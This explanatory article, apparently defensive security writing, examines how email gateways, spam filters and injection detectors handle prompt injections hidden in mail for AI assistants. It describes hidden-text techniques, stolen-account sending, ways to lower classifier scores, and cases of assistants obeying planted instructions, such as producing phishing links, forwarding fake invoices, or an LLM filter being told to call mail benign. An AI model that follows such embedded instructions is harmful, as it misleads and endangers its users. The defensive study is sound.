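# Email security gateways and spam filtering as defenses against injected instructions

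## How inbound mail is screened and what an injected instruction is

Email filtering automatically sorts inbound mail into messages to deliver and messages to refuse, set aside or delete. Mail providers and security companies built it to stop spam (unsolicited bulk mail) and phishing (mail that poses as something trustworthy to get a password or payment from its reader). Both target people, but many mailboxes are now also read by an AI assistant, a system based on a language model that summarises mail, drafts replies and, in some products, acts on what the mail contains. *The frontier AI era demands better email security architecture*, a 2026 blog post by the mail security vendor Proofpoint, cites Microsoft's count of more than 20 million paid seats for its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

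Anyone who can send an email can put text in front of such an assistant. An injected instruction is text placed in an email to make an assistant treat it as a command. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. How well existing filters can stop it depends on what they examine.

The running example is an invented invoice. Harlow Paper, a stationery supplier, emails a bill for £480 to the accounts clerk of a small firm. The clerk sees a greeting, an amount, a due date and an attached PDF. The message's code also contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI assistant summarising the email to describe the invoice as urgent. Text like this, which is in the code but invisible to the human reader, is called hidden text. This instruction is fairly harmless, but an attacker could hide a more harmful one in the same way.

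### From the sending server to the mailbox

Harlow's mail server looks up the firm's MX record, the public entry that names the server accepting mail for a domain, and opens a connection to that server. Screening starts at this connection. According to Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes*, the receiving system first checks the sender's reputation and rejects most spam at this point. A more detailed Microsoft description of the same stage also lists limits on how many messages a server may send in a short time and blocks on domains with a bad record. It says that these blocks, once critical, are "now relatively simple for bad actors to overcome". Harlow is a small sender with a clean history, so its message goes through.

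Authentication comes next, because basic email lets a sender put somebody else's address in the From line. Three standards address this. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the hosts that may send mail in its name (Kitterman, 2014, *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*). DKIM adds a cryptographic signature by which a domain's owner takes some responsibility for a message (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*). DMARC ties the SPF and DKIM results to the domain in the From line and lets that domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails. Its current version is *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026).

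Herr and Levine state that a DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain, not that the message is safe or desirable to deliver, and that the standard does not cover content analysis. Harlow's invoice passes all three checks because Harlow sent it. Some of the published lists are also so broad that a pass proves little. In *Lazy Gatekeepers*, Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2025) examined 12 million domains and found that 56.5% had an SPF record and that 34.7% of the domains allowed mail from more than 100,000 internet addresses, which makes forgery easier.

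In addition to using the standards, Microsoft compares the sender with the recipient's usual correspondents and looks for near-copies of familiar names and domains, such as an address with one letter swapped for a Greek one. All these checks concern who sent the message, and checks of its content come afterward.

Antivirus software scans the attachment. Then the organisation's own mail flow rules run, such as one that notifies a manager about mail from a particular sender. Next, machine learning models score the header, body and links for signs of phishing, while other models look at the structure of the text and how often particular words occur (a technique that is two decades old). If a link or attachment seems suspicious, the system can open it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where software observes what the file or page does. The paid Defender product does this for every attachment.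 Harlow's PDF is ordinary, and the email has no links.

Based on these checks, the filter assigns the message a class, called a verdict. Microsoft's anti-spam classes are bulk, spam, high-confidence spam, phishing and high-confidence phishing, and a separate policy handles spoofing. Cloudflare's mail filter sorts messages into malicious, spam, bulk, suspicious, spoof and clean. Neither list has a separate class for injected instructions, so a product that uses these classes has to put a message containing them in one of the existing classes.

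According to Microsoft, the filters first reach a verdict on a message, and the organisation's policy then determines where the message goes. It can go to the inbox, to the junk folder, where the user can still open it, or to quarantine, a holding area outside the mailbox where blocked messages wait for review or deletion. The exception is high-confidence phishing, which always goes to quarantine, where only administrators can view it by default. If Harlow's invoice gets a clean verdict and lands in the clerk's inbox, Microsoft can still check a link in it again when someone clicks it, and can remove the message after delivery if it reassesses it as spam, phishing or malware.

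### Mail gateways and API-based mail security

Many organisations add a separate filter in front of their mailbox provider's own. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) found that 75% of the organisations in its dataset, all with Microsoft mailboxes, routed mail through a separate filtering service first. Phishing still reached these organisations, and most of the phishing emails in the data came from internet addresses whose mail had reached inboxes both with and without the extra filter.

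A mail gateway inspects inbound mail before it reaches the mailbox. The organisation usually changes its MX record so that all outside mail arrives at the gateway, which blocks some messages and forwards the rest. Because the gateway holds each message while checking it, it can also alter the message. Cloudflare's *Understanding Email Security Deployments* describes gateways adding warnings to the subject line, rewriting links and adding a header that records the verdict for downstream systems.

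API-based mail security checks a message after it reaches the inbox. The product connects to the mailbox service through its programming interface, and the service sends it a copy of the message. If the product flags the message, it asks the service to move or delete the original. Cloudflare says this request usually comes under two to three seconds after delivery. But neither Microsoft nor Google guarantees how quickly it will act on the request, and both limit how many requests a product may make, so the message stays in the inbox longer during a busy period or an outage. When a move fails, Cloudflare's product tries again every five minutes.

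An organisation that accepts the delay of inspecting mail after delivery gains mostly convenience, since it needn't reroute its mail. It can also see messages between colleagues, which never cross the gateway. Mimecast's *Choosing Email Security Deployment Option* recommends the company's gateway to customers who want inspection before delivery, and its API product to customers who already rely on Microsoft's filtering. The two designs are also merging. Proofpoint announced a combined product for June 2026 and argues that clean-up after delivery can no longer keep pace with attackers. Proofpoint has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells gateways, but Cloudflare, which offers both designs, also recommends the gateway, partly because other software may read the mailbox. A ticketing system or an archive can take in a malicious email moments after it arrives, and no API-based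 product can then remove it from that system. An assistant that processes new mail automatically is exposed in much the same way.

### Why an assistant can take an email for a command

When a clerk asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the software combines the request with the text of the emails and gives both to the model as a single input. In an account of its own defences, Microsoft says indirect prompt injection occurs when outside text is combined with the user's prompt and the model misinterprets part of that text as legitimate instructions. White-on-white lettering and non-printing characters can hide that part from the user, but the attack requires neither and can use a plain text file.

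Older technology had the same problem. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the fix, a redesign that moved the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by passing commands and data separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command.

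Language models have no equivalent so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argued that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. He therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He would put more effort into limiting what an assistant can do than into keeping bad text away from it.

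An AI assistant receives its input as one stream of tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this stream contains reserved markers showing where each message begins, followed by a label for its source, such as the user or a tool that fetched an email. Nobody can type a reserved marker into an email, because an imitation turns into ordinary text. Even a very small network could learn to use the markers and labels to tell who wrote what, but training doesn't force a model to do so. In normal conversations, short requests come from users and blocks of raw data come from tools, so style and layout indicate the source almost as well as the markers do. Models end up relying on a mixture of all these cues, which fails when somebody writes an email that looks like a message from the user.

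Edelman and colleagues measured how often AI assistants follow injected instructions. In one test, an assistant received an everyday request, such as to read the latest email and add any meeting it mentioned to the calendar. The researchers planted a different everyday task in the data the assistant retrieved, written to look like a new request from the user. Every model tested carried out the planted task more than 95% of the time, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time. In a second test with more dubious tasks, Claude Opus 5 complied with 28.6% of requests from the user and 29.7% of those from planted text, so the source made almost no difference.

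These were careful forgeries of style and formatting, and in the second test the researchers let them through without any of the clean-up that a real mail tool might apply. Harlow's sentence is just a request in the wrong place, with no forged style or formatting, and a current assistant may well ignore it.

Some researchers are trying to build a separation between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) gives a token one internal representation when it is part of an instruction and another when it is part of data, whereas a conventional model uses the same one for both. Until such a method works reliably in commercial assistants, catching messages with injected instructions before they reach the model is an appealing defense.

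### Spam, phishing and injected instructions compared

The three kinds of message differ in whom or what they are for, and this changes what a filter has to prevent.

| | Target | What must reach the target | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | A person, as a possible customer | A visible message, preferably in the inbox | A few readers out of very many click, reply or buy |
| Phishing | A person with a password, money or access | A visible message that looks genuine, often with a link or attachment | The person gives up information, pays or opens the file |
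| Injected instruction | An assistant | The text alone, visible or not, in any message that the assistant reads | The model follows the instruction |

Spam and phishing fail if nobody looks at them, but Harlow's hidden sentence can succeed without the clerk opening the email if the assistant includes that email in a summary. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that some attacks may need no input from the user. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists documents and calendar invitations, as well as emails, as possible carriers.

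An injection can succeed without harming the user. Microsoft counts an injection as successful once the model follows the attacker's instruction, but treats it as a security vulnerability only if it results in something like a leak of private data or an unintended action. If the clerk's summary calls the £480 invoice urgent, the injection has succeeded but done almost no damage. If the assistant can send mail, the same weakness could let the attacker send phishing links to the clerk's colleagues, in messages that pass every authentication check because they come from the clerk's real account.

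### Four measures of a detector

A detector is a rule set or model that scores a message for injected instructions. The score might run from 0 to 1, and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a message. Suppose that 1,000 emails arrive, that 20 of them carry an injected instruction, and that the detector produces these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
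|---|---|---|---|
| Carry an injected instruction | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Legitimate | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it wrongly flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are attacks, here only 18 out of 67, or about 27%. An administrator working through the flagged mail would find nearly three harmless messages for every attack.

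Suppose a higher threshold leads the detector to flag 14 of the attacks and 7 legitimate messages. The false positive rate drops to 0.7% and precision rises to 67%, but recall falls to 70%. According to Google's machine learning course, precision usually rises with the threshold but is not certain to.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If 2 of the 1,000 emails were attacks instead of 20, precision would be under 4% with the original recall and false positive rate. Accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, is of little use here because a detector that never flagged anything would score 98% on the mail in the table. Google advises against using accuracy when one class is rare.

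Microsoft's service agreement sets a target of more than 99% effectiveness against ordinary spam, with fewer than one false positive in 250,000 messages. The detector in the table wrongly flags one legitimate message in 20.

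## What existing spam and phishing filters catch and miss

Conventional filters have no category for injected instructions, so they stop a message that contains one only if something else about it looks suspicious. Whether it does depends largely on the sender. Suppose two attackers copy Harlow Paper's £480 invoice, replace the bank details with their own and include the hidden sentence asking the assistant to call the bill urgent. One sends it from a throwaway domain, registered the day before under a name close to Harlow's. The other uses a stolen password to send it from the real account of Harlow's bookkeeper.

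### One invoice from two senders

| Signal | From the throwaway domain | From the bookkeeper's account |
|---|---|---|
| Sender reputation | Probably trips, because the domain is new and imitates a familiar one | Does not trip |
| Bulk sending | Trips only if the attacker mails many firms | Does not trip |
| Bad links | Does not trip, because there are no links | Does not trip |
| Attachments | Does not trip, because the PDF is ordinary | Does not trip |
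| Urgent wording | Does not trip if the filter scores only visible text | Same |
| First contact | Trips | Does not trip, because the bookkeeper writes every month |
| Hidden text | May trip | May trip |

A filter will probably catch the invoice if it comes from a throwaway address, because of the sender's reputation and because the sender has not written to the recipient before. Neither check examines the hidden instruction, so the filter would treat the invoice the same way without it.

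Attackers can also exploit the good reputation of legitimate senders. Microsoft (2026) found that a phishing campaign was using ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing platform. At its peak, the campaign sent more than two million messages a day. The platform's servers have an established reputation and its mail passes authentication, so the phishing looked more like ordinary marketing. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing email, analysed by the mail security vendor Barracuda, that contained hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. The email came from a public-sector domain, showed the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it get past reputation-based filtering.

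A stolen account is even better for the attacker, but only if its owner already corresponds with the target. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes phishing sent from compromised business accounts, which was exposed partly because the sender's domain had no prior contact with the target company. Harlow's bookkeeper writes to the clerk every month, so an attack from the bookkeeper's account would lack that signal.

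Barracuda tried something similar inside a single organisation. Its *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes attackers who control an employee's account and use the employee's own Copilot to draft an email to the chief executive in the employee's writing style. According to ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations*, traditional security systems missed the activity because every email came from a legitimate, authenticated account. Mail from a supplier's stolen account also comes from a legitimate, authenticated account, but unlike internal email, it crosses the gateway.

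Bulk sending matters less for injected instructions than for spam, because one email to one clerk is enough, and a single invoice from Harlow's account looks like the rest of the bookkeeper's mail. Some invoice fraud is sent in bulk. In a separate post, Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails that posed as the target companies' chief executives and asked for payments of nearly $50,000. If an attacker added an injected instruction to a campaign like that, the volume might expose it.

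Link and attachment checks can detect little when an email's only attack is an injected instruction. The invoice contains no address for a link check to look up. A sandbox has no behaviour to observe, because an instruction in the email or the PDF does nothing until a model reads it. These checks have more to detect when an attacker combines an injected instruction with a conventional attack, but they may still fail. Barracuda's sample had a password-protected attachment with the password in the message, which the company calls a blind spot for traditional controls.

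Filters score urgent wording because phishing usually has to hurry its reader. With an injected instruction, the attacker can keep the email calm and have the assistant add the urgency in its summary, which the mail filter never checks. A filter that scores hidden text may still react to the word "urgent" in Harlow's white sentence, but some analysis deliberately leaves hidden text out. Microsoft's Defender can read the visible words from an image of the message, which defeats phishing emails that break up suspicious words with invisible characters. White text on a white background doesn't show up in the image, so that layer cannot find Harlow's instruction, though others might.

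The version from the bookkeeper's account can therefore trigger at most two signals, hidden text and urgent wording, and only because of the sentence in white text. A visible instruction without urgent words would trigger neither.

### Two demonstrations from July 2025

The claim that injected instructions bypass email filters often rests on two demonstrations, published within two weeks of each other, that tested different things.

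*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack that a researcher submitted to 0din, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI products. The attack email contained hidden text but no links or attachments. When the recipient asked Google's assistant, Gemini, to summarise the email, the summary ended with a phone number to call and a false warning that the recipient's password had been stolen. Figueroa writes that "spam filters see only harmless prose" in such a message. The post demonstrates the effect on Gemini but reports no test of any particular filter, so its claim about filters is a reasonable inference.

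A mail filter can strip invisible text from inbound mail and isolate messages that contain it, and Figueroa's advice includes both. In Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing*, the analyst Mitch Ashley nonetheless said that there was no protection from this form of attack. TechBriefly (2025) reported that Google was strengthening its defenses and had no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

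The other demonstration, *Weaponizing LLMs* (2025), did involve a filter. An engineer at Immersive, a cybersecurity training company, used a mailbox behind Mimecast's gateway and chose a link that should look suspicious because it was unencrypted and led to a bare IP address. When an email contained the link openly, the gateway either treated the message as spam or blocked the link. The engineer then replaced the link with hidden text from which an assistant could produce it, and the gateway delivered the email. When asked for action items, Gemini presented the user with the link.

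Clicking the link brought up only a redirect notice, and Mimecast did not check the destination. Rewriting links at the gateway could not have helped, because this link was created after the gateway had finished processing the email.

The same gateway blocked the same destination when the link was in the email, but not when the assistant composed the link. One such success is enough to show that link checking at the gateway does not extend to links an assistant composes later, but it doesn't tell us how often the attack works. Immersive does not say how many attempts it made, and the engineer mentions that Gemini sometimes got it wrong, either showing a link that could not be clicked or repeating the instructions to the user. The test also did not vary the sender, so we don't know whether a gateway would have rejected the same text from a throwaway domain. It covered only one gateway and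 one assistant, as they were in mid-2025.

ReversingLabs reports on a later demonstration in which researchers at the security company Forcepoint sent an email to a single summariser running without safeguards. Of the 1,009 characters that reached the model, 472 were hidden from the reader, and the summaries contained only information from the hidden part. Ben Gibney, a Forcepoint researcher, said the work proved that the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions. That claim goes further than the test supports, because most companies do not run an isolated summariser without safeguards in production, and the test did not include a mail filter.

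### Injections in real mail

Mail security companies can look at what attackers actually send, and for most of 2026 they found few instructions meant for assistants.

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the mail security vendor Sublime Security described the injections in the mail that Sublime inspects. They count any hidden text meant to sway an AI system as an injection, even if it contains no instruction. Less than 1% of these injections were meant to make a model do something it shouldn't. Most were meant to make a phishing email look harmless to a filter.

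One example is a fake renewal notice for cloud storage. Its sender had copied the small print of a genuine Adidas newsletter into the message at a font size of zero, apparently so that a filter would mistake the message for marketing. Spammers were padding their mail with innocent words long before language models existed. Sublime flagged the message because it impersonated a brand, used urgent language, contained suspicious links and came from a first-time sender. The other example is a fake health insurance announcement that contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Sublime's AI analyst identified the irrelevant passage itself as an attempt at evasion.

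Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct cases in the week of the interview, and said of the tactic, "We did not see it work". Sublime can report only the messages it noticed, so his count excludes any that fooled it completely. The messages he saw failed because each was still a complete phishing email, and the hidden text did not remove the link, the false brand or the unfamiliar sender.

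The same was true of the campaign from compromised business accounts that Scholten and Filar, also at Sublime, described in June. Its hidden text was disguised as web browser data to confuse an AI-based filter. The rest was ordinary phishing: a document link that didn't lead to a known document service and redirected from a Google address to a malicious one, a deadline, and an unrelated email thread pasted in. Sublime's detection used all of these as signals. Text meant to influence the filter still accounted for almost all the injections the company was seeing.

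Microsoft's researchers looked for injections on a much larger scale, searching customers' mail for a group of invisible characters that had become well known as a way to hide instructions for AI models. The first version of the search kept matching harmless emails that contained the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters. After the team excluded those emojis, most of the remaining matches were also harmless, such as messages from mail gateways and from researchers running tests.

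On February 9, 2026, daily hits jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million. Microsoft examined a sample and found no instructions to an AI. The senders were advertising business loans and had put an invisible character in the middle of words like "funding" to hide them from filters searching for those words. The heavy phase lasted about three months. According to Microsoft, layers of its filter that did not depend on the invisible characters, including sender and link reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages.

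That figure is Microsoft's own, and it is a good result against bulk phishing. But the sample came from a search that was designed to find injected instructions and instead returned millions of ordinary phishing emails. Because none of the messages contained injections, the figure can't be used to estimate recall for them.

Attacks that do address the assistant appeared in October 2026. In Barracuda's sample, as Mascellino describes it, the attachment was meant for the human recipient. The hidden text was a backup in case the recipient overlooked the email, since the assistant might then present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority action that changed a vendor's payment details.

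*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) summarises a campaign, found by Sublime, that is even closer to the Harlow example. The emails carried invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company. They posed as messages from the target's chief executive or co-founder, usually to its financial controller, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Hidden text told any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its PDF to an address at the target's own domain, presumably to get the invoice into the payment queue. Sublime tested the text on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it.

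Trent lists five signals behind Sublime's detection. Two concern the injection: the hidden instruction and the invisible characters that encoded it. The other three are typical of what conventional fraud filters look for: a request for money from an untrusted sender, signs of business fraud in a first message, and a fabricated email thread. An attacker who used the Harlow bookkeeper's account and replied in a real thread would avoid most of those three.

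Sublime Security's researchers caught several of these attacks partly with signals that the company's advertising rules out. Its product page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, argues that because the attacks don't target users, "traditional detections and behavioral signals can't be used to catch these attacks". That claim is closer to the truth for an email whose only suspicious content is the instruction, but none of these campaigns sent one.

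### Hiding text from a scanner and instructing an AI

Hidden text found by a filter is worth checking, but it may not contain an instruction. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* criticises the security market for now using one label for two threats. Text counts as prompt injection only if it instructs an AI. Scanner evasion, which is much older than language models, means disguising text so that a filter fails to recognise it. Both use nearly the same hiding techniques.

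By Mimecast's definition, the hidden newsletter, the romance novel and the loan emails are all scanner evasion, although Sublime calls the first two injections. Some messages are both scanner evasion and injection. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a September 2025 email that posed as a Booking.com invoice and contained a hidden instruction for a language model to classify it as benign. The instruction was aimed at the filter rather than the clerk's assistant.

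The distinction matters because legitimate mail often contains hidden text, such as the footers, accessibility markup and template leftovers that Mimecast mentions. Suppose 100 emails have hidden text and 2 of them contain an injected instruction. A filter that flagged all hidden text would have a precision of 2%, and would still miss any instruction written in plain view. Telling the cases apart requires working out what the hidden text is for, which purpose-built detectors try to do by analysing the words themselves.

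Mimecast proposes a second pass that checks the hidden content against known attacks, the sender's reputation and the way that sender normally formats mail. It sells a product that does this but gives no figures for how well it works. Checking reputation would not help against the bookkeeper's stolen account, but checking formatting might, if none of Harlow's previous invoices had a line of white text.

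Steve Wilson, who co-chairs an AI security project at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is more optimistic about hidden text as a signal. He told ReversingLabs that arbitrary injections are hard to detect, but deliberate concealment is much easier. A defender can begin by asking why an email has so much content that its recipient cannot see, without deciding whether any particular sentence is a malicious prompt.

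How much this helps a defender depends on how the text is hidden and how much of it there is. Once the flags are excluded, the invisible characters in Microsoft's search are so rare in normal mail that Microsoft considers them a strong sign of abuse. White or tiny text is a much weaker sign because legitimate senders also use it. Nearly half the text in Forcepoint's test email was hidden, which would stand out, but Harlow's attacker needs only one sentence.

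A related check compares the HTML and plain text versions of the body that many emails carry. Most people see only the HTML version, but an assistant may read the plain text one. In TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents*, Daniel Rapp of Proofpoint says that in some recent attacks the two were completely different. A large mismatch is evidence that something is wrong with the message, but it doesn't show whether the extra text is an instruction.

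### How common injected instructions are

The vendors' figures do not show how common these attacks are across all email. Sublime's figure of under 1% is a share of the injections it saw, not all mail, and Barracuda did not say how widespread its campaign was. Both companies also sell protection against these attacks. Even so, people in the industry have described the threat as small so far. Addison (2026), of the security company Darktrace, put the number of documented victims at only a handful in May. Wilson saw signs that attackers were experimenting and that tools were on sale in underground communities, but no evidence that this had become a routine, large-scale email technique.

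Independent researchers have counted injections elsewhere. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages and verified injections on 11,722, or roughly one in 100,000. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* analysed about 200,000 real résumés collected over several years and found hidden injections in about 1%, a far higher rate.

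Neither rate applies directly to email, which has different senders and passes through filters first. But the gap between them, a factor of about 1,000, may reflect a difference in incentives. Applicants have good reason to think software will read their résumés and benefit directly if they can sway it, whereas most people who put up a web page have no such incentive.

The same reasoning would explain why injected instructions have been rare in email. Bertiger and Wescott expected few attacks on AI agents that manage mailboxes until such agents were the norm. They also suggested that developers already defend against the obvious attacks, which pushes attackers towards other tactics. If the shortage of targets is the main reason, attacks should become more common as companies give assistants access to their mail. The invoice campaign that Sublime found came five months after Bertiger and Wescott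 made their prediction.

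## How a detector looks for injected instructions in an email

A mail filter judges an email largely by who sent it and where its links lead, but a detector for injected instructions has to judge the text, including any hidden from the recipient. Extracting that text takes several steps, and products differ in which steps they include and in what order. The Harlow Paper invoice, which contains an instruction in white text for AI assistants to call the bill urgent, can illustrate every step.

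### From the raw message to a verdict

The detector first separates the message into its parts. Harlow's email has a subject line, an HTML body, a plain text copy of that body and a PDF. The detector needs to check all of them, because an attacker can put instructions in any part that the assistant reads and the detector skips. PDFs are particularly difficult to check. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDF files, describes attacks that alter a font so that the text on the page differs from the text a program extracts.

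Next, the software compares the text a person would see with the text a program can extract. *PhantomLint* (2025) argues that detection should not depend on how the text was hidden, because a check for one technique, such as white text on a white background, misses the others. It describes five others, including tiny lettering, full transparency and text underneath an image. To catch hidden text regardless of technique, software can render the email as an image, read the words off the image and compare them with the words in the code. For Harlow's invoice, the difference is one sentence, which the detector marks as hidden and keeps for scoring.

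Normalisation converts what remains to plain text. The software decodes encoded passages, replaces lookalike letters with ordinary ones, and removes invisible characters and formatting code. It has to do this after the comparison, which needs the formatting code that makes Harlow's sentence white. Removing formatting code also prevents some false alarms. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen ready-made detectors. One of them, PIGuard, wrongly flagged 24.6% of passages from software documentation, but 5.6% after Liu stripped out the formatting code.

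Most detectors can read only a limited amount of text at once, so long threads need to be split. In Liu's test the limit ranged from 512 tokens, which is less than a page and a half of ordinary prose, to 2,048. Some detectors ignore everything after the limit, so they never score an instruction at the bottom of a long thread. Others divide the thread into pieces, score each one and use the highest score.

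Splitting an email thread into small pieces gives a detector more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless threads that have 20 pieces. In large pieces, the surrounding text can make the instruction harder to detect. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven ready-made detectors on commercial contracts. One detector recognised three out of four bluntly worded instructions on their own, but flagged only 2% of the contracts into which the researchers had inserted those three.

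Harlow's email is short enough to score in one piece. Suppose it scores 0.6, and the filter then adjusts the score using information about the sender. The score might rise to 0.85 if the email is a first message from a day-old domain, or fall to 0.45 if it comes from the bookkeeper's stolen account. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter would catch the email from the new domain but miss the one from the stolen account. If sender information could only raise the score, the email from the stolen account would stay at 0.6 and still get through. A lower threshold could then catch it, but would also cause more false alarms on mail from familiar senders.

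How the detector arrives at the 0.6 depends on what kind of detector it is.

### Written rules

A written rule flags text that matches a pattern, such as a phrase telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Rules take very little computation to run, and an administrator can see which one matched. Khodayari and colleagues used 3,963 such phrases in their web survey and then checked every match by hand, which a mail filter can't do.

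Heimann and colleagues wrote five patterns based on published attack phrases before looking at any contracts. The patterns matched two of the nine test instructions and wrongly flagged 0.29% of the contracts in one collection and none in the other. None of the eleven ready-made detectors beat this short list at both catching attacks and avoiding false alarms.

Two out of nine is still poor, and anyone can reword a sentence to avoid a known phrase. Harlow's attacker wouldn't need to, because the hidden sentence is only a request for a favourable description, with no instruction to disregard anything.

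### Word-frequency classifiers

A classifier can learn from labelled examples which words suggest an attack, much as spam filters do. It first turns the email into numbers with a method called TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it occurs often in this email but rarely in others. A common version is:

value of a word = (1 + ln *f*) × ln(*N* / *n*)

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the email, *N* is the number of emails in the training collection and *n* is the number of those that contain the word. Suppose the collection has 10,000 emails, of which 2,000 contain "invoice" and 50 contain "assistant". If Harlow's email uses "invoice" three times and "assistant" once, "invoice" gets a value of 3.4 and "assistant" gets 5.3.

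Logistic regression then combines the values into a score between 0 and 1:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Each *x* is the value of a word, and each *w* is a weight learned in training. The weight is positive if the word is more typical of attacks and negative if it is more typical of harmless mail. The constant *b* is the value of *z* before any words are counted. With invented weights of 0.9 for "assistant" and −0.2 for "invoice", and *b* at −4, *z* is 0.09 and the score is 0.52.

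This kind of classifier needs only the text and runs on an ordinary processor. However, an attacker can lower the score without changing the instruction. For example, adding a harmless word with a value of 3 and a weight of −0.5 lowers the score from 0.52 to 0.20. The classifier also ignores word order, unless its developers include pairs of neighbouring words as extra features.

### Fine-tuned transformer classifiers

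Developers usually build a detector from a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They start with one already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on passages labelled as attacks or harmless. The detectors in Liu's test had between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), which is small for a language model. Because a transformer processes words in context, it can in principle distinguish a request to ignore last month's invoice from a request to ignore the user.

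These classifiers are fast. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2, a widely used detector from Meta, took an average of 44 milliseconds per text when Lan, Kaul and colleagues measured it in *From Detection to Decision* (2026).

But detectors often learn the style of known attacks. Heimann and colleagues generated 504 short instructions that varied in purpose, wording and addressee, and compared how detectors scored them. Adding a stock attack phrase at the beginning raised the larger Prompt Guard 2's average score from 0.04 to 0.94. Seven of the eleven detectors scored an instruction lower when it was addressed to an AI system than when it was addressed to "you", which is the opposite of what an injection detector should do. Detectors would probably miss a sentence like Harlow's, which addresses AI assistants politely and contains no stock phrase. Liu also found that a detector does best on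 text in the same form as its training data, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good score on another.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the email and a question, such as whether any part of the text is meant to influence an AI system that reads it. The judge needs no list of phrases or training on attacks, and it can recognise Harlow's request by its meaning.

Lan and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 as a judge with Prompt Guard 2 on 47,611 texts. At the default threshold, GPT-5.5 missed 17% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of harmless texts. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 93% and wrongly flagged 10%. GPT-5.5 took an average of 3.9 seconds per text. That delay hardly matters for email, but an organisation would also pay for a model call on every message it receives. When the researchers set the thresholds to allow only 1% false positives, GPT-5.5 caught 8.4%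 of attacks.

Heimann and colleagues got much better results. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, flagged none of the clean contracts and gave every contract with an inserted instruction a higher score than the same contract without it. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly as good at finding attacks, but it also flagged at least 80% of contracts containing a harmless request for AI systems to mention the effective date. A supplier that asks AI tools to quote its invoice number would have the same problem. Using Opus to recheck only the contracts Haiku flagged removed these false alarms, caught 90% of attacks and cost 6.5 times less than using Opus on every contract.

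The two studies' results probably differ more because of their tests than because of their models. Heimann and colleagues based their main test on nine instructions about a single contract topic, while Lan and colleagues mixed several benchmarks, including disguised attacks and harmless texts full of attack vocabulary. Lan and colleagues also tried a two-step design, in which a small classifier settled the clear cases and GPT-5.5 the uncertain ones. This saved very little money because the classifier wasn't accurate enough. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, it had to send more than 91% of all texts to GPT-5.5.

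A judge's results also depend on how the developer phrases the question. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tried several wordings with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. With the plainest wording, the model caught 11% of attacks. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93%, but it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one benchmark. Because a judge is a language model, the email can also contain instructions for it, as the fake Booking.com invoice of September 2025 did.

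### Methods that read a model's internal activity

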